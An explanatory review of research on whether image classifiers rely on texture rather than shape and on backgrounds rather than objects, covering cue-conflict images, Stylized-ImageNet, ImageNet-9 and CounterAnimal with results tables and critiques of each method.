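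ImageNet-Sketch tests a strong shift from natural photographs to sketches when the model is a ResNet trained on ImageNet. A model trained on unfiltered web images has already seen millions of sketches, so its score mostly measures how well it recognises a familiar kind of picture. Huang and colleagues still describe the dataset as a test of a strong shift in their 2026 comparison of methods for adapting CLIP.

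## Experiments that set texture against shape

Relying too much on texture could explain networks' low accuracy on drawings, but drawings differ from photographs in too many other ways to test the idea. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) instead made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People mostly named the shape, while convolutional neural networks (CNNs) mostly named the texture. In later experiments, networks that favoured shape were not reliably better at recognising drawings. Researchers also disagree about whether networks depend more on texture than on shape.

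### How style transfer combines two objects

Geirhos and colleagues first took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and turned them into black silhouettes and line drawings. People recognised both much better than networks did. But the networks had not been trained on silhouettes, so their errors could have come from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than the missing texture. The team therefore wanted pictures that looked more like photographs.

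The experiments used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one picture, such as a cat, in the texture of another, such as elephant skin. The algorithm runs pictures through a trained network and adjusts the pixels of a new picture in many small steps. It matches the network's responses to the cat at each position, which keeps the cat's contours in place. It also matches how often features occur together anywhere in the elephant skin, which carries over the texture but not its layout. The resulting picture of a cat with elephant skin is called a cue conflict image.

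The team used 16 everyday categories, including cats, elephants, clocks, bottles and airplanes, each covering one or more ImageNet classes. Each category had ten object pictures and three texture pictures. For man-made objects, the "texture" was often a picture of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. All four networks in the study classified all of these source pictures correctly. The team made five images for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. It excluded the 80 images with matching shape and texture categories from the analysis.

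Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer.

### How people and networks answered

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50 whose answers matched the shape in 11.7% of the images and the texture in 48.4%. Its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. This calculation leaves out the other 39.9% of its answers, which matched neither.

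In the original study, shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet.

The human figure partly reflects how hard the textures were to name. Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, and this group still showed a substantial shape bias. Hermann and colleagues calculated that the group named the right texture only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. A person who cannot tell which object a texture came from has little choice but to name the shape. Hermann and colleagues also point out that style transfer relies on a network trained on ImageNet, so the images are not independent of the kind of model they are used to test.

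As a check, Geirhos and colleagues set texture against shape in a different way, by filling silhouettes with textures. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, although the team considers them harder to interpret.

### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks learn texture because it is enough to classify most ImageNet pictures. To remove this shortcut, they created Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet picture in the style of one of 79,434 paintings, chosen at random. A cat might now have the brushstrokes of a seascape, so its texture no longer indicates its class.

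BagNets are networks that can only use small patches of a picture and not how the patches fit together. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet, even after training on Stylized-ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on Stylized-ImageNet after the same training. Classifying the stylized pictures therefore requires a network to combine information from larger areas.

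Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so the architecture can evidently learn to classify by shape. The network also reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for a network trained on them. The network trained on ordinary pictures scored only 16.4% on stylized ones.

Training on both datasets and then again on ImageNet alone raised top-1 accuracy slightly, from 76.1% to 76.7%, and made the network more useful for locating objects in pictures. On a benchmark of noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions, joint training lowered the error score from 76.7 to 69.3. Training on stylized pictures alone gave 77.3, slightly worse than ordinary training, despite the 81% shape bias. This is probably partly because that network was less accurate on clean pictures.

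These results suggested that networks fail on drawings because they learn to rely on texture, which suffices on ImageNet, and drawings lack the familiar textures. On this account, a network that used shape would recognise the drawings. If so, networks with a higher shape bias should be more accurate on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and raising a network's shape bias should raise its accuracy on them.

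### Shape bias as a predictor of accuracy on drawings

Gavrikov and Keuper tested the prediction in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* They compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, because comparing different architectures could confuse the effect of shape bias with the effect of architecture. None of the 48 was trained on images from outside ImageNet, labelled or unlabelled. The table shows some of their results.

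| Training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer training recipe (torchvision V2) | 17 | 80.3 | 41.6 | 28.4 |
| Ordinary | 21 | 76.2 | 36.2 | 24.1 |
| NoisyMix augmentation | 32 | 77.1 | 45.8 | 31.2 |
| Noisy pictures | 51 | 67.2 | 36.6 | 20.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52 | 75.8 | 46.8 | 32.6 |
| Strong adversarial training | 72 | 54.5 | 34.8 | 18.6 |
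| Stylized-ImageNet only | 81 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 30.1 |

The network trained on noisy pictures and the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix have almost the same shape bias, but their accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch differs by more than 12 points. The newer recipe gives the lowest shape bias in the table, but its network is more accurate than the Stylized-ImageNet one on ImageNet-R. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes to the pixels, shows most clearly that higher shape bias need not bring higher accuracy. As this training gets stronger, shape bias keeps rising, while accuracy on drawings first improves a little and then falls well below the ordinary network's.

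Shape bias predicts ImageNet-R accuracy better among the twelve networks trained with some form of augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures). In their published figures, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.58, or 0.96 without the network trained on noisy pictures. The association therefore holds for most of these methods, but it does not extend to other changes in training. MoCo V3, a method that first learns from unlabelled pictures, improved from 31.7% to 37.1% on ImageNet-R when trained ten times as long, while its shape bias rose only from 30% to 33%.

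Among networks that were not adversarially trained, Gavrikov and Keuper report a moderate correlation between shape bias and what they call generalization to concepts, which is the average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and Stylized-ImageNet. This average somewhat favours shape-biased networks, because stylized images are made by nearly the same process as cue conflict images, and accuracy on them varies far more between networks than accuracy on the other two sets.

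The texture account explains results on photographs even less well. Among the 48 networks, those with a higher shape bias tend to be less accurate on the original ImageNet pictures and on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-A, only strongly texture-biased networks improved much, and the best of them scored 16.7% with a shape bias of 17%. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet scored 2.4%, so a preference for shape is not enough to do well on ImageNet-A.

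The relation can also reverse when the architecture varies. Hermann and colleagues compared 16 high-performing networks of different designs and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy had a higher shape bias. Within one architecture, however, most of the training changes that raised shape bias lowered ImageNet accuracy. A correlation from one collection of models is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if someone changed a particular network's shape bias.

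### Shape or variety in the training pictures

Most methods that raise shape bias train on altered pictures, which also makes the training data more varied, so either the use of shape or the variety could improve accuracy on drawings. Hermann and colleagues provide useful evidence because they added alterations to a ResNet-50's training one at a time. Each row of the table includes all the changes above it.

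| Change to training | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Larger crops | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
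| Longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Overall, shape bias tripled and accuracy on sketches rose by 8.1 points, but the individual changes support the texture account less well than these totals do. Colour distortion alone added 5.7 of those points, with a modest change in shape bias. The last three changes raised shape bias by another 26 points but accuracy on sketches by only 0.7. ImageNet-Sketch is black and white, so a network that has learned not to depend on colour has an advantage on it, whether or not it pays more attention to shape.

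The later changes may still have helped somewhat. Ordinary accuracy fell by nearly 5 points over those three steps while accuracy on sketches held steady, so a benefit from shape could have offset a general loss. But the table shows that accuracy on sketches does not rise by a similar amount with each added point of shape bias.

The crops matter because standard training uses random crops of each picture, some covering as little as 8% of its area. A small crop of a cat may contain only fur. Even without the other alterations, replacing random crops with a fixed centre crop raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy by about 6 points.

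Three of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks come closer to separating the effect of shape from that of variety. All three trained on added pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, but one learned to label the shape, another the texture, and the third a mixture of both. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was 36.8% with texture labels, 40.6% with shape labels and 40.8% with both, compared with 36.2% for the ordinary network. The differences on ImageNet-Sketch were similar.

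Training on unfamiliar pictures thus did almost nothing in this case unless the network learned to recognise the shapes in them. This is the best evidence for the texture account among the 48 networks, but the gain of about 4.5 points is less than a tenth of the gap between ordinary photographs and ImageNet-R. The network trained with both labels also did as well as the one trained with shape labels, so discouraging the use of texture was unnecessary.

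Results on corrupted pictures suggest that variety in the training images matters more than shape bias. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that pretraining on edge maps, which show only the outlines in a picture, raised shape bias without consistently improving accuracy on corrupted pictures. Training on stylized pictures raised both. The paper suggests that stylization may help simply as augmentation, and that the higher shape bias is mostly an unrelated by-product. It tested noise and blur rather than drawings, so its results address the wider claim that shape bias makes networks robust, not the specific claim about sketches.

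The results of Hendrycks and colleagues fit a mixed explanation, in which a preference for texture could account for at most some kinds of natural shift. DeepAugment and AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by twice as much as training on stylized pictures did, without any step designed to teach shape. Some of the methods they tested consistently helped when textures and other local details changed, but not when the location of the photographs changed.

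### Shape information that does not reach the answer

A network may classify an image by its texture because its internal values do not encode the shape, or because they encode both and its last layers favour texture. To distinguish these cases, Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained simple classifiers to identify the shape or the texture of a cue conflict image from the networks' internal values. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

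From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%. From the equivalent stage of ResNet-50, they identified the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%. Both networks therefore hold much more information about shape than their answers suggest. In both, the shape became harder to identify in the layers after this stage.

Hermann and colleagues also trained new networks on images with conflicting cues, including large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Given this and the Stylized-ImageNet results, the texture bias more likely comes from ImageNet and the way researchers train on it than from a built-in inability to learn shape.

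If the networks do represent shape, their low accuracy on drawings could come partly from how the last layers weigh that information. But these tests used cue conflict images, which still have photograph-like detail, so they do not establish that the same networks represent the shape of a line drawing equally well.

### Does a forced choice measure reliance?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that cue conflict images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, but not how much it relies on each. Reliance is how much accuracy the network loses when one cue is missing. A network that follows one cue in a conflict may still be able to recognise objects from the other cue alone.

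They also object to the images. Style transfer carries over colours and small shapes along with texture, and it covers the background as well as the object, so the texture occupies more of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about the background. Removing the texture around the object raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on stylized pictures does, even though the networks and the shapes were unchanged.

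Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories. They shuffled the tiles of a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt the overall shape and those of a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt smaller parts. They smoothed away texture with a filter that kept strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test, with 200 milliseconds per picture. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

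| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without fine texture but lost nearly three quarters of it when the small tiles moved. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But the same table shows that networks and people differ in their use of texture. With smoothing, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy, while people lost only 2%.

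The comparison between cues is fair only if the alterations were equally severe, and the paper's own measurements suggest that they were not. On a scale where the unaltered picture scores 1, a nearly identical smoothing filter left a texture score of 0.52, while shuffling the small tiles left a shape score of 0.18. Shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated tiles meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no alteration completely removes one cue while leaving the others intact.

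### A reply with matched damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to make the alterations comparable. They described each picture with a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at different scales and positions, without using a neural network. They then calculated how well these measurements separate the categories:

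J = (spread between category averages) / (spread within categories)

The damage done by an alteration is 1 − J(altered) / J(original). If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25.

Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a blur, which removes texture, and of an elastic distortion, which disrupts shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur. The researchers take this as evidence that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

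The reply identifies a real flaw but does not settle the question. Jiang and colleagues replaced both main alterations, so the reversal may come from the choice of blur and bending rather than from the matching. Blur also softens outlines. In one typical setting it left 57% of the original score on one measure of shape, so part of the lost accuracy may reflect damaged shape. The team also fitted the damage scale to the same 800 pictures that it then altered, using up to 512 dimensions. With so many dimensions for so few pictures, the categories may look better separated in the original pictures than they would in new ones. Jiang and colleagues say their conclusions depend on the alterations, models, pictures and measurements they chose.

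### What the ratio hides

Shape bias also doesn't show how often a model gives either a shape or a texture answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. A model can also raise its score just by giving fewer texture answers. This explains part of the increase in the experiment by Hermann and colleagues. If the share of texture answers had stayed at 48.4%, the last network in their table would have had a shape bias of 44% instead of 62%.

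Kim and colleagues built a test set that shows shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each picture, a model ranks all 1,000 classes and scores 1 if the right class comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The model's sensitivity to each cue is its average score on the pictures that show that cue.

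On this set, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 49%, compared with 77% on the cue conflict images. The choice of classes affects this figure, so it does not prove that networks have no preference on ordinary pictures. The separate sensitivity scores are more informative. Adversarial training considerably raises shape bias on cue conflict images, but it did not increase sensitivity to either shape or texture. This may be why the adversarially trained networks in Gavrikov and Keuper's study did so poorly on sketches. Storing a network's values with less numerical precision likewise raised its shape bias on cue conflict images but lowered its sensitivity to both cues.

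Recent work has begun to distinguish a model's preference for shape over texture from its reliance on texture. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a large shift towards shape on cue conflict images, but describes it as a change in preference rather than reduced reliance on texture, and treats suppression tests as complementary.

### Models trained on pictures and text

Models trained on more data or with text often have a stronger shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper cite two studies for the trend with more data, including *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), but they also give a counterexample. A ResNet-50 whose training included 100 million additional images did better on most tests than the ordinary network, but both had a shape bias of 21%.

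CLIP came closest to people in the suppression experiment, but its results on cue conflict images are less consistent. Kim and colleagues tested three image networks from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, on these images and found a statistically significant bias toward shape in only one. All three showed a bias toward shape on Kim and colleagues' own test set.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) examines models that answer questions about images in words. These models seem to favour shape by default. Asking for the "texture" moved their answers towards texture but did not fundamentally change which cue they relied on. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), networks trained with language guidance moved markedly towards shape on cue conflict images made from a small version of ImageNet.

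Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that much of CLIP's high accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch depends on the drawings in its training data. The same drawings could have taught CLIP to use shape, so its preference for shape may not explain the accuracy. Measuring the shape bias of the models they trained with and without renditions would help show whether the preference comes from the text or from the drawings.

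## Experiments that change or remove the background

Networks may also depend on what surrounds an object. Cropping away the background raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, but it also enlarged the object, and ObjectNet differs from ImageNet in much more than its backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) came closer to changing only the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. The wrong kind of background lowered the accuracy of networks trained on ImageNet by 6 to 14 percentage points, far less than the 40 to 45 points that networks lose on ObjectNet.

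### How the team built ImageNet-9

ImageNet-9 groups 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, musical instrument, primate and fish. Each has 5,045 training and 450 test images. The classes were combined because every image needed a bounding box, a rectangle that annotators had drawn around the object, and the original classes had too few images with one.

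To make background-only pictures, Xiao and colleagues removed everything inside the box around the object. For most other versions they used GrabCut, an algorithm that traces an object's outline. They left out pictures with more than one box and checked the test set by hand to remove outlines that missed the object or included much of the background.

| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
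| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Background only, black | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Background only, tiled | Covered with copies of the background | Unchanged |
| Silhouette | Black, but with its outline | Unchanged |
| Foreground only | Unchanged | Black |
| Same-class background | Unchanged | From a random picture of the same class |
| Random background | Unchanged | From a random picture of a random class |
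| Next-class background | Unchanged | From the next class in a fixed order, so always wrong |

The pasted backgrounds came from the tiled pictures, which the team made by repeating the largest strip outside the object's bounding box until it covered the object. A neural network could have filled the object's area more smoothly, but it might have added an insect to a flower because insects often sit on flowers.

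### The background gap

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scores 96.2% on the original pictures and 76.3% on those with random backgrounds. The background does not explain this whole drop of 19.9 points, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. Pictures with same-class backgrounds have the same flaws, and on these the network scores 82.3%. Only the other 6.0 points depend on which class the background came from. This difference is the background gap:

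background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random-class backgrounds

The gap probably underestimates the background's full effect. "Bird" covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a same-class background for a duck may be a forest. A background from a random class will also sometimes match the object's class.

| Network | Training | Original (%) | Same-class background (%) | Random background (%) | Gap (points) |
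|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ImageNet | 95.6 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 95.8 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Nine classes only | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Nine classes only | 97.2 | 90.6 | 78.0 | 12.6 |

Networks trained only on the nine classes had larger gaps, up to 22.0 points, and the team could not explain why. Training with narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and neither more images nor adversarial training reduced it noticeably.

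As networks improved on ImageNet, their accuracy rose on every version, including the background-only pictures. It rose faster on the pasted pictures, and the background gap tended to shrink. Better networks therefore get more information from backgrounds, but misleading backgrounds reduce their accuracy less. The trend is loose, though. EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but EfficientNet-B0 has twice the gap.

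*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large CLIP model scores 91.9% on random backgrounds, compared with about 78% for the best networks in the 2020 study. The paper does not give the model's accuracy on same-class backgrounds, so the gap between its scores on the two kinds of background is unknown.

### What networks learn from the background alone

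Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures without the object. These networks classified 42% to 49% of the original pictures correctly, while guessing would give 11%. Part of this accuracy may come from clues the team left in by accident. For example, the size of the black rectangle reveals the size of the object. A network trained only on objects on a black background got about 23% of the background-only pictures right.

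Ordinary ImageNet networks scored only 12% to 21% on the tiled backgrounds, either because they use background information less or because the images are so unusual.

People seem to get less information from backgrounds than networks do. Zhu, Xie and Yuille compared the two on 127 ImageNet classes in *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016). People were better than networks at naming the object when it was visible, but much worse when only the background was shown.

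### Backgrounds that mislead and backgrounds that help

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a ResNet-50 predict the background's class. The most misleading insect background made the model classify up to 52% of the other objects as insects.

The 87.5% figure measures a worst case and gives little information about the effect of typical backgrounds. With 450 test images per class, each object could be paired with up to 3,600 backgrounds from the other eight classes. If each background independently had a one in 1,700 chance of making the network misclassify the object, about 87.5% of objects would still have at least one background that did.

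The team then found that the background in ordinary photographs helps a network far more often than it hurts. For about 35% of the test pictures, a network trained on the original nine-class pictures classified the full picture correctly but failed when the same object had a random background. For only 3%, the network got the original picture wrong but classified the object correctly on a random background.

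The 35% figure is probably too high because it doesn't control for the effect of pasting. This network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the original pictures to 73.8% with same-class backgrounds and 53.6% with random ones. Rough edges from pasting may have caused some of the errors that seemed to come from losing the original background.

### Training with random backgrounds

A network cannot learn to rely on the background if the background is unrelated to the label. To test this, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds. It scored 71.3% with same-class backgrounds and 71.5% with random ones, so the gap between the two disappeared.

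Its accuracy on original pictures was 73.2%, compared with 86.0% after ordinary training. Most of this loss seems to come from training on pasted pictures, and only about 2 points from losing the background as a clue. Another network in the study, trained on pasted pictures with same-class backgrounds that it could use as clues, reached only 75.0% on the originals.

*Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* supports this reading. Researchers trained networks on unlabelled images and removed or swapped the backgrounds of only some of them, typically 10% to 30%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures rose by 0.6 to 1.8 points, so reducing a network's use of backgrounds need not make it worse on such pictures.

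### Limits of the pasted pictures

The task has nine broad classes, which makes it different from ordinary ImageNet classification. Backgrounds might matter less with 1,000 classes, because water is a good clue that an animal is a fish, but a lawn does not help to tell one terrier from another. They might also matter more, because the object may clearly be a dog but its breed may be uncertain, and some classes do differ in their usual surroundings.

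The pictures also look unnatural. A dog may float in front of a repeated strip of coral, with mismatched light and scale. Using backgrounds from the same class controls for the effects of cutting and pasting, but these backgrounds tend to suit the object better. Part of the accuracy gap may therefore come from how implausible the other combinations are, and few real photographs contain anything like them.

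Image generators can produce more convincing scenes. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) used one to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. A CLIP model's accuracy averaged 23.8 points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others.

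The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* reports that people rated the edited pictures 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object. But the comparison has no counterpart to the same-class backgrounds, such as pictures the generator had edited to show an ordinary setting, so it is unclear how many of the 23.8 points come from the editing itself.

### CounterAnimal: real photographs sorted by background

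Real photographs avoid these problems. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected animal photographs from iNaturalist for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* and labelled each background by hand as snow, grass, water, sky or one of ten other types. They measured how accurately one CLIP model classified each animal against each background.

CounterAnimal includes animals for which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background form the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background form the "hard" group. For polar bears, the model's accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass. The dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

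| Model | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (used to choose the groups) | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP models lost less accuracy between the groups, but more training data did not reliably help unless it was filtered for quality. The team also concluded that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP to the background associations in this dataset, although results on the usual ImageNet test sets suggest the opposite.

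### Did the choice of groups create the difference?

CounterAnimal has a selection problem like ImageNet-A's, because Wang, Lin and colleagues used one CLIP model's results to choose the groups. They repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 instead. The ResNet-50's drop in accuracy grew from 15.4 to 27.7 points, while the CLIP model's shrank from 30.2 to 19.7. In each version, the model used to choose the groups had a larger drop than any other model of its kind.

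The team thinks CLIP and ImageNet networks have learned different background associations, so each kind needs its own test. This is plausible, but it also means CounterAnimal cannot show which kind depends more on backgrounds in general. The larger CLIP models lost about as much on either version. For example, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lost 15.1 points when the groups were chosen using CLIP and 14.1 when they were chosen using the ResNet-50. The comparison reversed mainly because ImageNet networks lost more on the second version.

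Chance also inflates all the drops to some extent, though it cannot explain an average drop of 30 points. An average animal has about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs. If a model's true accuracy were 60% in both groups, the difference between its two measured accuracies would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, which is more than the 5-point threshold. Choosing the best and worst backgrounds then exaggerates the difference, as it did for ObjectNet's rooms. Photographs that happen to be easier or harder for one model will also often be so for others.

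The team checked whether the hard backgrounds were rarer in training by searching LAION-5B, a collection of web images, for each animal and counting the backgrounds among the top results. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals listed. For example, snow appeared behind 17 polar bears and grass behind one. This supports the idea that familiarity matters, although many of the counts are tiny.

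The easy and hard photographs may differ in more than their backgrounds. Vultures are "easy" against the sky and "hard" in trees, but a vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread. Rubinstein and colleagues cut out the animals and placed them on grey. The drop in a large CLIP model's accuracy from easy to hard photographs then shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The drop should have disappeared if the background had caused all of it, so the hard photographs seem to be harder for other reasons too.

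A second method gives the model the object's location but leaves the background visible. With it, the drop shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence, because the background could still influence the model. Both methods also used the correct label to pick out the animal in the picture, so their accuracies are higher than a real system would reach.

Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining errors. They hid groups of image patches from a CLIP model and measured how much the score for its predicted class fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors were background-driven. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

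By this count, misleading backgrounds account for only 1 or 2 of the 14.5 points between the groups. But the method cannot detect errors caused by the lack of a helpful background. For example, a network might recognise a vulture partly from the sky behind it. When the vulture sits in a tree, the network has to rely on the bird's appearance alone and confuses it with a similar bird. The method attributes this error to the bird, although the usual background would have prevented it. The ImageNet-9 results suggest that such cases are common, since the network in those experiments needed the background far more often than it was misled by it.

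### Background as evidence

Using the background can be reasonable, because some objects are hard to identify without their surroundings. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) object to the habit of calling every link between object and background a "spurious correlation". They cite an experiment on part of ImageNet in which a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly classified nearly 75% of the pictures that an object-only classifier got wrong.

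Bayes' rule shows when the background should change an answer. If the object's appearance and the background are independent within each class, then

odds of A over B = prior odds × how much the object favours A × how much the background favours A

Suppose a photo shows a distant, blurred cat in snow. The cat's appearance favours a cheetah over a snow leopard by 10 to 1, but snow is 50 times more common in pictures of snow leopards than in pictures of cheetahs. If the two animals are equally common, the odds are 5 to 1 for the snow leopard. Snow leopard is therefore the best guess, although it will be wrong for a cheetah photographed after a rare snowfall. If the cat is close and sharp, its coat might favour the cheetah by 1,000 to 1. The odds are then 20 to 1 for the cheetah, so the snow should not change the answer.

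A network therefore uses the background badly when it misclassifies a clearly visible object because of the scene. This is the more worrying interpretation of the ImageNet-9 results, since most of the objects are easy for people to recognise. A network can also weigh the background correctly for its training data and still fail when the odds of finding an object in a given scene change. ObjectNet deliberately changed these odds by assigning rooms at random.

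Janouskova and colleagues run a classifier on both the full picture and a crop of the object, then combine the two predictions, rather than suppressing the background. The simplest version keeps the more confident prediction. On a difficult set of mushroom photographs, this raised the accuracy of a CLIP-like model for biology from 19% to 38%. For ImageNet, however, they located the object by giving the detector the object's correct name, which a classifier would not know in advance.

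### Small objects need their surroundings most

Bayes' rule also implies that the background should matter more when the object provides little information. An image retrieval experiment in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) fits this prediction. Meivar and Avidan gave networks an object and had them find others of the same category among about 845,000 objects in photographs, then repeated the search with everything outside the object turned grey.

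The ten networks kept between 28% and 67% of their original accuracy. On average, they kept 20% for the smallest third of the objects, 42% for the middle third and 80% for the largest. For each search that hiding the surroundings corrected, it caused 4 to 52 others to fail, depending on the network.

Greying out the background removes useful evidence, but it also creates a new, misleading background, which has more influence when the object is small. In the searches this spoiled, the networks' description of the object had become more similar to those of objects on plain backgrounds than to those of others in its own category. The searchable pictures also kept their natural backgrounds, so the grey queries did not match them. The black backgrounds in ImageNet-9 and the grey ones in the CounterAnimal test also act as misleading backgrounds, so neither test shows a network an object without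 any context.

### How much of ObjectNet's drop could come from backgrounds?

If random rooms lowered an ImageNet network's accuracy as much as random backgrounds do in ImageNet-9 (a background gap of 6 to 14 points), they would explain roughly a seventh to a third of the 40 to 45 points lost on ObjectNet. ObjectNet's own comparison of rooms does not give a firmer estimate, because chance alone could produce most of the difference it found.

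The effect of backgrounds on ObjectNet accuracy could be smaller or larger than the background gap. It could be smaller because a kettle in a bedroom is a milder mismatch than a dog in front of a coral reef. It could be larger because the strips that Xiao and colleagues pasted behind objects seldom contain other complete objects, so the background gap leaves out most of the effect of ObjectNet's clutter.

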